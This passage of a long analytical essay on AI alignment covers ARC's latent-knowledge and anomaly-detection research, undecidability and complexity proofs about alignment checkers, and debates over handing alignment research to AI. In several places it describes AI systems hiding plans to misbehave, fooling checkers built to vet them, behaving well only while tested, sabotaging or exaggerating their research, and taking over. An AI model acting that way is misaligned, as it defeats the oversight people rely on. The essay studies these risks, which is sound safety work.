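All this assumes that a model believes things. Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no formal definition of knowledge and rely on signs of it instead. The clearest sign is that some feature of the network's calculations correlates with a fact about the world, and that this correlation improves the network's predictions. The vault's predictor passes this test, since it would get the video wrong if it ignored the picture in front of the camera.

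The signs are less clear for a language model. It has learned to predict what many different writers would say, including liars and misinformed people. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites research that found patterns in networks' internal activity that correlate with whether a statement is true. But well-informed people believe the truth on most questions, so such a pattern might track either the truth or what those people believe. To tell which, we need questions on which well-informed people are wrong and the model is right, and we can rarely be sure we have found one.

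It may also be unclear what an honest answer would be. Friedl and colleagues define it as the answer that the AI's picture of the world makes most probable. This definition works only if the AI and people use the same concepts. The researchers also ask what honesty would mean for a question about something missing from the AI's picture.

Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and an AI that knows about viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and someone asks the AI whether there was miasma. People would like it to say yes if the guests caught flu from each other, because that is what they are really referring to when they say "miasma", and no if somebody poisoned the guests. An AI could be sincere and still answer differently.

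If there is no fact about what a model believes in such cases, then ELK has no solution there, however good our methods become. ELK is still a real problem, because Christiano and colleagues restrict it to plain questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is in the vault.

### The Center's later work

The Alignment Research Center went on to look for ways to avoid translating the AI's concepts at all. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a way to tell whether a diamond really stays in the vault or only appears to. We would find out why the predictor expects to see a diamond on ordinary days, and raise an alarm when it expects to see one for some other reason, without needing to know what that reason was.

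*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tried alarms of this sort on models trained to give wrong answers in certain situations. The alarms worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. Nobody has turned the idea behind these alarms into a precise mathematical conjecture, and it is "mostly on the back burner", according to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account from 2026.

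Instead, the Center has been working on how to estimate the chance that a model will do something terrible. The obvious method is to run the model many times and count, which is hopeless if disasters are very rare. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a disaster happens only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of a disaster is then

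(1/1,000,000)³ = 1/10^18

We would need about 10^18 runs to discover this by counting disasters. If we know the model has this structure, we can estimate the probability of each condition separately and multiply them, which takes only about three million runs.

The Center conjectures that there is always a way to use a network's structure to estimate its average behaviour at least as well as by running it. The explanation behind the estimate could be as long and obscure as the network itself, because a computer program would read it and people wouldn't have to understand it. This is quite different from a reporter that answers in English, and the conjecture isn't about what the model believes.

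So far the Center's methods compete with or beat sampling on several simple mathematical problems and on some small networks, mostly with random settings. In a talk published as *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of the Center describes earlier tests on small language-model-like networks, after which the team moved to simpler ones. Several obstacles remain before the methods could help with a real AI:

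- A finished network might be so scrambled that nobody could learn anything from its code beyond what they could learn by running it. The Center hopes to get around this by watching the network's structure form during training.
- The methods need a description of the inputs a real model will receive, which is much messier than random numbers.
- Somebody has to define what counts as a good outcome, a part of the plan on which the Center has spent very little time.

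David Matolcsi, who used to work at the Center, explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he became sceptical of its plans. One worry in the discussion is that an explanation of an AI's training performance could leave out the AI's secret plan to misbehave, because the plan may not affect that performance. A researcher who has since returned to the Center replied that in 2026 the Center had much clearer answers to most of these questions, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

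Christiano also returned in 2026, as executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. He calls its approach the most promising backup plan in case ordinary methods fail. He estimates a 20–30% chance that ordinary methods will fail before AI is broadly superhuman. By failing, he means that people could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over.

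In the remaining 70–80% of cases, Christiano thinks existing methods would be good enough in principle, though people might still apply them too poorly to prevent a takeover. None of those methods solves ELK for every possible model, so his estimate implies that people can probably get useful work safely from AI up to that level without a worst-case solution.

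## The halting problem and other formal reductions

The Alignment Research Center wanted a method that would work for every model training might produce. Other researchers have studied a stricter requirement, a test that can determine for every possible AI program whether it is aligned, and have proved that no such test exists. Their proofs are reductions in the strict mathematical sense, starting from the halting problem, which was proved unsolvable in 1936. That 1936 proof doesn't depend on an unproved assumption, so it can't be undermined by a discovery like OpenAI's algorithm, which disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The implications for building an aligned AI are much less clear.

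### From halting to alignment

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Running the program doesn't settle it, because a program that is still going after a year might stop tomorrow.

Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem. If a program H could solve it, we could write another program, C, that reads the code of any program and uses H to determine whether that program would halt if given its own code as input. C then runs forever if H outputs "halts", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When C is given its own code, H's output about C is wrong in either case.

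To carry this over to alignment, suppose someone has a perfect checker that reads the code of any AI and reports correctly whether it will always behave well. Take any program p and input w, and an assistant that we already know behaves well. We build a new assistant that does the following whenever a user asks it something:

1. It runs p on w.
2. If p stops, it answers the user exactly as the good assistant would.

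If p halts on w, everyone gets good answers. If p runs forever, nobody gets an answer, which we count as a failure. The new assistant therefore behaves well exactly when p halts on w, so we could use the checker's verdict to determine whether p halts. No program can do that for every p and w, so the perfect checker can't exist. The translation takes a few lines of code.

An assistant that never answers is useless but might still count as safe. To cover that case, we change step 2 so that the assistant does something terrible once p stops. The assistant is then safe exactly when p runs forever, so a perfect safety checker would again solve the halting problem.

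The checker could also settle Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Suppose p tests these numbers in turn and stops if it finds one that isn't. The checker could then determine whether the conjecture is true just by inspecting our assistant.

In 1953 Henry Rice proved a much more general theorem. Rice's theorem states that if a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can decide, for every program, whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of how a program is written, such as whether its code is shorter than 100 lines, which is easy to check.

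Several papers apply these theorems to AI. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used them to show that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI would harm people, or whether people could contain it. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, give a similar proof for alignment. They assume we already have a perfect judge, a program that reads an AI's input and output and accepts or rejects the output. For every input there is at least one output the judge accepts, and for some input there is at least one it rejects. Even with this judge, no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI will produce an acceptable output for every input.

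They also describe a more direct trick, in which a model contains a copy of the checker. The model runs the checker on its own code and misbehaves on some input if the checker approves. Every checker therefore has at least one model that fools it. (Since the model contains the checker, it can't be smaller than the checker, so this trick alone doesn't rule out a checker that is right about every smaller model.)

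A more intelligent checker wouldn't help, because an AI that checks other AIs is also a program. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) considers a checker with access to a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether an ordinary program will halt. The oracle can't do the same for programs that use it.

### Every program and one program

Undecidability applies only to questions about infinitely many programs. For a yes-or-no question about a single AI, some program always gives the right answer, because either "print yes" or "print no" is correct. We may not know which, but Rice's theorem gives us no reason to expect that finding out will be hard.

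The theorem also applies to calculators. No program can decide, for every program, whether it adds numbers correctly. People still build calculators that add correctly, because they choose a design they understand and don't have to judge every other design.

It is easy to build an aligned AI by the standard of Melo and colleagues. Their judge accepts at least one output for every input. If it always accepts "Sorry, I can't help with that", a program that prints only this sentence is provably aligned. The program is useless, but it shows that the theorem can't mean that aligned AI is impossible. The theorem doesn't address how hard it is to build a *useful* aligned AI.

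The reduction therefore applies to perfect checkers, while people usually care about building aligned AI. A perfect checker could be used to solve the halting problem, but a working aligned AI could not, so the proof does not give a lower bound on the effort of building one.

Still, people sometimes need to judge programs they didn't choose. A company might want to run an AI that a stranger wrote, or an attacker might have altered its own. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but not one that sometimes answers "can't tell". A checker that approved only programs it could prove safe would never approve a dangerous one, but it would also reject some safe ones.

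We could also check what a program does within a fixed number of steps by running it for that long. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) analyses a time-limited test of whether a program does the same thing as a known one. The test is decidable, but it misses dangerous programs that run too slowly for the danger to appear within the limit.

### Building from proved parts

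Melo and colleagues argue that aligned AI is still possible. They propose that engineers stop trying to align arbitrary models and instead start from a few components proven safe, combining them in ways proven to keep the result safe. Engineers could build infinitely many systems this way, all with a guarantee of safety.

Their main example is an ordinary neural network. It does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so we know it halts. If its input is L bits long, we could in principle try all 2^L inputs and have the judge evaluate each output. Alignment is then decidable, but checking it this way is impractical. A 32×32 grayscale image with 8 bits per pixel has L = 8,192, and 2^8192 has 2,467 digits.

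They also suggest a much less demanding method, which is to have the judge check each of the network's outputs before the system sends it. If the judge rejects an output, the system instead sends a stock answer that the judge is known to accept. Nobody has to understand the network, and the system provably never sends anything the judge would reject.

The proof is valid and covers a useful kind of system, but it takes the judge as given. Melo and colleagues admit that writing a judge is the main difficulty in practice. A language model could be the judge, but the proof would then guarantee only that the system passes that model's judgment, even where the model is wrong.

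The guarantee also weakens when the network runs in a loop, as it does in an AI agent that acts, looks at the result and acts again. The loop might never end, and a judge that examines one output at a time doesn't examine the whole sequence. If the judge allows any payment under $1,000, an agent could pay out $900 a thousand times. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps. They add that an agent that always halts isn't necessarily aligned, though it is possible in principle to find out whether it is.

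"In principle" here includes computations that would be very hard to run in practice. The suggested limit is something like 2^80 steps rather than 2^1,000,000, but even 2^80 steps would take a million computers, each doing a billion steps a second, about 38 years.

### What the restriction costs

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) grants that people can check one fixed, finite system by exhaustive search, but argues that the search can take impossibly long in the worst case and that checking one system isn't enough. A truly general AI would rewrite itself, so people would need a guarantee for every version it might become.

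Its argument about these versions uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. It follows that no general method can certify safety properties across all possible finite machines. But a real system has to be safe only in the versions it can actually reach, and its designers can limit those.

The paper's most original theorem is about self-modification. It treats this as an update rule, which takes the current program and produces the next one. The theorem makes three assumptions:

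- The effect of an update depends only on what the current program does, not on how its code is written.
- The rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.
- A program that never answers anything counts as unsafe, and is still unsafe after an update.

Under these assumptions, no checker can decide, for every starting program, whether an update will leave its safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status.

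Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a lasting certificate is available only for a system that eventually stops changing what it does, and calls such a system narrow rather than general. If that were right, a system could not be both general and provably safe.

But the conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, as a small example shows. Let questions and answers be whole numbers, and call a program safe if it answers every question, a definition the paper uses in one of its own examples. To update a program, run it on questions 0 and 1. If the two answers are the same, the next version adds one to each of the old version's answers. If they differ, the next version never answers anything.

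This rule meets all three conditions. It makes some safe programs unsafe, such as the one that repeats the question back, and it leaves a silent program silent. But if the starting program answers 0 to everything, its successor answers 1 to everything, the next answers 2, and so on. The system never stops changing, yet we can prove that every version is safe. The theorem is about a checker that must handle every starting program, whereas a designer can choose which program to start with.

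The restriction does have a price, however, and the paper is useful on what people would pay:

- They could allow the AI only a fixed menu of updates. The theorem may then no longer apply, but the AI loses some of its ability to improve itself.
- They could make the AI stop after each update until someone has checked the new version, which costs time.
- They could require a formal proof of safety before each action. The AI then can't take a safe action if the proof is too long.

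No theorem establishes how large these drawbacks are. Every such test will reject some safe systems, but these needn't be the ones people want. The paper also uses "general" in an unusual sense. A language model whose weights stay fixed during use would count as narrow because it has stopped changing, even if it can translate, write software and prove theorems.

A bigger drawback of building only from proved parts, at least today, is that it would mean giving up the method that has produced all the most capable systems. Developers make these systems by training a network, which produces billions of numbers that nobody designed. Programmers have proved that a few compilers and small operating systems meet their specifications, but nobody has done anything comparable for a large language model.

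Gumbau Mezquita proves that for any checker that looks at only finitely many of a program's answers, some program will pass by behaving well on those and badly elsewhere. This is a real limit for developers who depend heavily on testing, but it doesn't apply to checkers that read the code. For example, we can tell from the code that a program consisting only of "print no" will never print "yes", without trying every input.

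The paper also argues that a supervisor must be as general as the AI it supervises, and so would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. But Lean isn't general at all, and it checked an AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. A narrow checker works when the AI has to supply a proof, because the checker then only needs to follow each step. We don't yet have a formal statement of "this AI is safe" for the AI to prove.

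### Checking for very rare failures

Even when a question is decidable, the answer may take too long to compute. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that this is true of AI safety. It presents five "pillars of impossibility", one of which is that checking for very low error rates is coNP-complete.

A problem is in the class coNP if a counterexample lets us quickly verify that the answer is *no*, just as a problem is in NP if we can quickly verify a *yes* given a suitable proof. The standard coNP-complete problem is tautology, which asks whether a logical formula is true for all 2^m settings of its m yes-or-no variables. Nobody knows a method that solves it quickly in the worst case.

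In Yao's proof, an AI receives m bits and acts either safely or unsafely. Its error rate is the share of the 2^m possible inputs on which it acts unsafely. The checker has to decide whether the error rate is at or below some threshold.

The reduction turns any Boolean formula into an AI. The AI treats its m input bits as values for the formula's variables, then acts safely if the formula is true for those values and unsafely if it is false. Its error rate is zero if the formula is a tautology and at least 1/2^m otherwise, because it then fails on at least one input. A checker with an error threshold below 1/2^m can therefore decide whether the formula is a tautology.

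The proof is correct for those thresholds, but they are extremely low unless the inputs are very short.

| Bits in the input | Possible inputs | The proof covers thresholds below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 29 | About 540 million | 1 in 540 million |
| 100 | About 10^30 | 1 in 10^30 |
| 1,000 | About 10^301 | 1 in 10^301 |

Yao applies the result to safety standards such as one failure in a billion, and writes that they fall in the intractable region "for any sufficiently complex system". The table shows the opposite, because one in a billion is below the limit only if the input has 29 bits or fewer. Even at 29 bits, a computer can easily try all 540 million possible inputs. For a system that reads even 1,000 bits, about the length of a text message, the proof covers only standards far stricter than anyone would set.

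If we can accept an error rate of one in a billion, we can use random tests. If a system passes about three billion of them without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below one in a billion, however long its inputs are. Running that many tests takes a lot of computation, but the amount doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the input.

Random tests are convincing only if they resemble real use. Yao anticipates this and defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a powerful AI may seek out rare situations instead of meeting them by chance, may change its environment, and may behave well only while people are testing it. These are serious worries and good reasons not to rely on random tests. But they concern AIs that deceive or exploit, and they would be just as serious if checking tautologies were easy, so the theorem adds little to them.

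The formula in the reduction is also a worst case. Developers don't have to build AIs whose behaviour encodes a hard logical puzzle, and could train or design systems to be easy to check.

Two of Yao's other arguments are about finding a safe AI rather than checking one. One is that safe AIs are extremely rare if only one of the 2^(2^m) possible yes-or-no rules on m bits is perfectly safe. For m = 10, the share is about 1 in 10^308. This rarity would matter if people chose programs at random, but they don't. Exactly one of the rules for m = 10 correctly reports whether a ten-bit number is even, and a beginner can program it.

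The other argument is that safe neural networks occupy zero volume among all possible networks, so training would almost never find one. The proof measures how far a network is from behaving unsafely, and assumes that this margin changes smoothly with the network's weights. But then a network with a positive margin would stay safe under any small enough change to its weights, so such networks occupy some volume, which contradicts the claim.

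### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

A different kind of lower bound applies to the number of messages that people and AIs have to exchange. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Aran Nayebi (2025) models alignment as a conversation with N agents, including at least one human and at least one AI, and M objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1.

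The agents start with different beliefs about the state of the world. They exchange messages and update their beliefs, and they succeed if their estimates of every objective end up within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ. The basic version of the model assumes that every agent is honest, perfectly rational and able to compute anything instantly. Nayebi reasons that if agreement takes a lot of communication even under these very favorable assumptions, it can only take more in practice.

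Nayebi's main theorem is that the agents will eventually agree. A separate lower bound shows that for some objectives and starting beliefs, any way of communicating takes a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to

M × N² × log(1/ε)

The proof constructs one hard case. Each agent privately receives a random number, and the objective depends on the sum of all the numbers. Nobody can guess anyone else's number, so the agents have to send each other enough digits. For two agents, Nayebi's argument requires at least

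log₂((1 − δ) / 2ε)

bits for each objective. If they want to agree to within 0.001 with 90% probability, that is log₂(450), or about 9 bits.

Even with a million separate objectives, the lower bound for one person and one AI is only 9 million bits, or about one megabyte, which is less than many photos. The bound becomes worrying only if the number of objectives is astronomical, as in Nayebi's example of a separate objective for every possible state of the world.

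The N² also looks too high. Nayebi gets it by adding up the bits that each pair of agents would need, as if every pair had to talk separately. But in the hard case, the agents could all send their numbers to one agent, which would add them up and send back the total. With 1,000 agents, that takes about 2,000 messages, while there are 499,500 pairs. Each message needs a few more digits to keep rounding errors small, but the total communication still grows much more slowly than N².

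The lower bound also concerns the worst case in another sense, because the random numbers for one objective can't be used to predict those for the next. Human values are hardly that independent. If we know someone hates cruelty to dogs, we can guess what they think about cruelty to cats. As Nayebi points out, an AI that has learned from human writing also starts out with beliefs closer to ours.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), the version published a year later, adds stronger bounds that grow with D, the number of possible states. D is often enormous because each extra yes-or-no detail doubles it. But these bounds hold only for certain ways of communicating.

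In one of them, the agents' beliefs differ by only a tiny amount, ν, and they learn about each other's beliefs by drawing random samples, which takes on the order of 1/ν samples. If they disagree only about a one-in-a-million event, they will need about a million samples before it is likely to come up. If ν shrinks exponentially as D grows, the number of samples grows exponentially. Nayebi concludes that in large state spaces, an AI will inevitably exploit gaps between its objective and what people wanted. The result is a good argument against relying on random sampling to find rare dangers, but sampling is unnecessary when an engineer already suspects that a valve might fail and can say so.

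Nayebi also calculates that two agents with limited computing power might need around 10^(10^13) steps to agree, even on one objective and to a very loose standard. That is far more than the number of atoms in the universe. But the figure is an upper bound on how long one particular algorithm takes, so it doesn't show that agreement has to take that long.

Nayebi concludes that people should give AIs a small number of objectives that nearly everyone can accept, and concentrate their checking on situations where mistakes would be dangerous. One candidate for such a set is corrigibility, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) presents a design for it. The agent keeps separate scores for obedience, for limiting its impact and for other norms, instead of merging them into one number. Obedience and limited impact take priority whenever the agent could gain something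 by ignoring them. Nayebi proves a limit on how often the agent would violate any of its safety properties, even if it has learned the scores slightly wrong and plans slightly badly.

That paper also uses the halting problem to prove that if an attacker can modify the agent arbitrarily, no program can decide whether the result will *ever* stop being corrigible. But a randomised program can fairly quickly certify the agent's safety over a limited number of steps. Although no program can check every possible agent, the paper gives a design for one that would be safe. The guarantee for this design holds only if training gives the agent scores close to the intended ones and makes it act on them. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to do that, and a halting proof has no bearing on whether they are right.

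## Handing alignment research to AI

Nayebi's corrigible agent is safe only if training gives it roughly the intended goals, and nobody knows how to ensure that. A popular plan is to build a trustworthy AI that is good at alignment research and have it work out how to align a far more capable AI.

This is a reduction used for optimism, much like Karnofsky's hope that a tool AI would do most of the work on Friendly AI. Let r be the work people would still have to do themselves once they had a trustworthy AI researcher. Then

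effort(aligned superintelligence) ≤ effort(AI researcher) + r

As Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), building the AI researcher is also no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since an aligned superintelligence could do the research. But the plan is promising only if the AI researcher is *much* easier to build, and neither comparison shows that it is.

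### Leike's plan

In 2022, Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed handing this research to AI. In *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* (2022), he sketches what a permanent solution would take: a mathematical theory of alignment, a fair way to find out what people value, training methods that align an AI fully, and a formal proof that these methods worked. For a model the size of GPT-3, just stating the theorem to be proved would take at least 175 gigabytes. Leike expects people to need a great deal of help from AI for most of this work. Until a permanent solution exists, alignment has to stay ahead of AI's abilities one generation at a time.

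In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike argues that people need only a "minimal viable product", an AI that speeds up alignment research. It doesn't need knowledge of biology or human society, an internet connection, a lasting memory or long-term goals. It may fail to mention flaws it knows about, as long as people have another way to find them. It can be expensive to run, because it isn't competing with other products. But people would have to examine its work very carefully, because an AI that helps design its successors could use that position to gain power.

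OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023. According to AXRP's episode *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever would build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem within four years. Leike told 80,000 Hours that existing methods wouldn't be enough, because developers train chat assistants by asking people which of two answers is better, which assumes that people can tell. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, but the plan continued.

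### Is research easier to judge than to produce?

Leike's plan relies on research being easier to judge than to produce. If it is, people can spend their time judging the AI's work, train it on their verdicts and discard the bad work. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives Sudoku as an everyday example of a task that is easier to check than to do. Solving a puzzle takes a long time because we have to try many candidates, but checking a finished grid is trivial.

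Leike finds the same difference in complexity theory. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means that for some problems, a computer can check an answer quickly but has no fast way of finding one. In the Facebook example, checking 300 given names takes only 44,850 comparisons.

But NP by definition contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, so it doesn't follow that alignment research is easy to check too. Leike himself gives examples where checking is harder than producing. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a string of gibberish is an encrypted dog. The halting problem is another example, since it is easy to write a program that stops but no general method can tell whether any given program will.

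The analogy with NP is weakest for claims that an AI is safe. Such a claim means that no realistic situation would lead the AI to do something catastrophic. This is like claiming that Facebook contains no group of 300 mutual friends. Anyone who found such a group could refute the claim in seconds, but nobody knows a general way to write a short proof that there isn't one. The analogy therefore gives good reason to think people could check an AI's report of a fault in a system, but little reason to think they could check its assurance that the system has none.

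Leike also offers evidence from NeurIPS, a large AI conference that gave some papers to two separate committees. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Much of that agreement could be due to chance. NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of its papers, so two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would agree on 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of them. Reviewers can also agree because they share blind spots.

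His better argument is that if people can't recognise good alignment research, then a person who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else, so doing the work without AI would be no safer. In the discussion of Leike's proposal under *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter answered that the more likely danger is that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws. The commenter gave the example of AES, a standard cipher that took perhaps a tenth as much effort to design as people had already put into learning which attacks a good cipher must withstand. Someone with that knowledge may find it easier to judge a cipher than to design one, but most of the work went into gaining the knowledge.

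### The circularity objection

People can use alignment research done by an AI only if they can trust it, and building an AI they can trust is the problem the research was meant to solve. Yudkowsky and Soares write in their 2025 book that the AI required would be "too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy" (quoted in *If anyone builds it everyone will plausibly be fine*).

Yudkowsky pressed the point in the comments on Josh Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025). Machine learning can turn an ability to check answers into an ability to produce them, but if we can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones, training will produce an AI that exploits our poor judgement. Yudkowsky asked Clymer to imagine a foundation in 2020 that believes human-level AI will arrive in 2050. The foundation trains an AI only on its own documents, and whenever it runs an essay contest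 to find its mistakes, the judges give the prize to somebody reassuring. He asked how that AI could ever learn to tell the foundation that its forecast is groundless.

Clymer replied with a chain of small steps. People would train an AI to simulate Yudkowsky working for three months. Copies of this simulation would create and test a simulation of him working for six months, which would create one of him working for a year, and so on. A faithful simulation would watch for mistakes in its successor. Going from three months to a thousand years of thinking takes about 12 doublings. If each has a 95% chance of going well, and nobody repairs the failures, the whole chain has a 0.95^12, or about 54%, chance of going well.

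Yudkowsky compared this to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140. Clymer accepted the comparison after changing "controlling" to "creating". The two disagree most about the first step, and the later steps don't help settle that disagreement. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that could successfully simulate him would already be dangerous. Clymer agrees that it might be dangerous by default and that preventing this is most of the work left for people, but he thinks experiments can show how to do it.

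The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2023) objects in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* that, even if the AI is harmless, a client who knows very little about the work can't make good use of an expert and may not be able to tell a real one from a fraud. He begins with a comic video in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink.

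Wentworth gives a deliberately crude AI example. Somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. A colleague looks inside the network and finds that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss is relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, and trusts the answer. Nobody notices that the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. They can't learn from this failure by trial and error because they don't know they have failed.

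His remedy is for people to learn more about aligning very capable AI themselves. He thinks even partial knowledge would help, so his objection is a matter of degree. People who understand half the problem can hand over more of it than people who understand none.

A critic of Leike's proposal used a hypothetical count to illustrate the danger of being fooled. If 2^200 possible proposals would look promising to a human reviewer but only 2^100 of those would work, an AI that picks at random from the promising ones has a 1 in 2^100 chance, or about 1 in 10^30, of picking one that works. Another commenter replied that the same count applies to proposals written by people, which succeed far more often than that. People don't pick at random from the promising proposals, because most of them are trying to find something true. The count therefore shows that reviewers can't rely on appearances alone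 and need some reason to trust how the AI arrived at its proposal.

In the same discussion, Leike pointed out that accepting a bad proposal is a worse mistake than rejecting a good one, since an AI can always write more proposals. Suppose an AI writes 100,000 proposals, of which 100 are good. If reviewers accept half of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones, they get 50 good proposals and 999 bad ones. To get mostly good ones, they would have to accept only something like 1 in 100,000 of the bad ones, which would let through about one. Leike doubted that people could be that reliable unaided, but was fairly optimistic about people with AI assistants pointing out flaws.

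### A weaker AI and checkable work

The circularity objection is decisive only if trusting the AI researcher is as hard as trusting a superintelligence. Carlsmith thinks it is easier, because the AI he has in mind does alignment research as well as the best human experts, and people could still supervise it.

The same piece of work is easier to judge when its author is less capable. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent a story that good. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. We normally judge a colleague's research both by reading it and by what we know about its author.

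He also divides research by how people can judge it:

- Some research improves a number, such as how accurately a network predicts text.
- In ordinary science, people judge a claim by experiments or mathematical proof. A good deal of alignment research is like this, for example testing whether a model trained to write insecure code starts misbehaving in other ways. Carlsmith calls it *empirical*.
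- In *conceptual* research, people can only think about a claim and argue over it. Philosophy is like this, and so are overall safety plans and much of the early work on eliciting latent knowledge.

Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual by how people can check it, not by how much thought went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because experiments could test it.

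Carlsmith would automate empirical alignment research first, because people have a good record of judging science and a much weaker one of judging philosophy. People could then use the automated research to find better ways of judging conceptual research. For example, they could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists who don't know the subject can recover the results with the AI's help. A method that works there might also help people judge alignment arguments they couldn't assess alone.

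Carlsmith answers the charge of circularity by arguing that creating an AI that does conceptual alignment research might take very little conceptual alignment research, just as creating an AI physicist needn't take much physics. This is a good answer about how the AI gets the ability, but a weaker one about whether we can trust it, because we can't test conceptual alignment research by experiment as easily as we can test an AI physicist's theories. Carlsmith grants that the argument for trusting an AI researcher would itself be partly conceptual. He also accepts that if people needed a lot of AI help to make that argument, the help would have to come from somewhere else, or the plan would be circular.

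An AI that secretly pursued its own goals could sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas. Carlsmith hopes that the first AIs good enough to do alignment research won't do this, or that people can detect and prevent it. Failing that, people might still get useful work from such an AI if they could check everything it produced, but he says this idea should scare us. It would also work much better for empirical research than conceptual research.

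*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even AIs that do alignment research without intending sabotage could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments, because the research involves many tasks that are hard to supervise. The paper criticises a plan in which people first confirm that their AI agents aren't secretly scheming, then use them to build a safety case for each new generation of AI.

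Handing alignment research to AI could fail if the studies it produces share the same mistakes. Suppose a safety case relies on five studies, each with a 10% chance of missing the same dangerous fault. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. If copies of one model did all five and share a blind spot, the chance could be as high as 1 in 10, the same as for a single study.

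*Can we get an AI to do our alignment homework for us* suggests that AI can do alignment research only if we could already do it ourselves. That is too strong as a general rule. Leike gives the example of an AI that proves theorems. A proof-checking program can confirm each proof, even if no person could have found it. The rule is more plausible for conceptual research, which has nothing like a proof checker.

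### What AI researchers have done so far

In a study published by Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested automated alignment research by having AI agents devise fixes for ten known faults. They scored each fix by how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour it closed. For instance, a fix that raised good behaviour from 60% to 90% would close three quarters of the gap. The agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. AI can evidently produce useful alignment research when there is a good way to score it. But the study's researchers chose the faults, so the trial didn't test whether an AI would notice a danger that nobody had named.

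This result supports Carlsmith's optimism about automating empirical research. It also strengthens a worry Leike took seriously in 2022. Most of his team's daily work was ordinary machine learning, so an AI that could do it could also speed up the development of more powerful AI.

For work that people can't score, Carlsmith suggests predicting how well an AI will do from how well its skills carry over to harder problems. Suppose people can check physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They could train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will also do well on level 3. But the step from 2 to 3 may differ from the step from 1 to 2, and Carlsmith warns that the method fails if the AI is deliberately misleading people about how it will behave.

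Language models also tend to prefer their own output to work by others, which is a serious problem for any plan in which AI helps to judge AI research. But Leike described an early experiment in which a model's criticisms helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone. These findings are compatible because a person can check a particular flaw once someone points it out, but has to trust a verdict on overall quality. For now, AI therefore looks more useful for finding flaws in research than for judging how good it is overall.

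None of this shows whether people can trust AI research that nobody can check. Probably no trial could show this directly, since someone has to know the right answer to score the result. Carlsmith's string theory experiment comes fairly close, because the physicists wouldn't know the answer but the people running the experiment would. The AI's habits also matter. If a model exaggerates its achievements, as Redwood Research found some do, its safety assessment would be of very little use to people who couldn't check it.

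### When a chain of steps makes progress

Whether Leike's plan works depends on two quantities at each step: the hardest thing people have to check before they can trust the next AI, and the hardest thing they can check with help from the AIs they already trust. Here is an invented example, with difficulty on a scale from 0 to 25.

| Next AI | Hardest check needed | Hardest check people can do |
|---|---|---|
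| First AI researcher | 8 | 10 |
| Its successor | 14 | 15 |
| Superintelligence | 21 | 18 |

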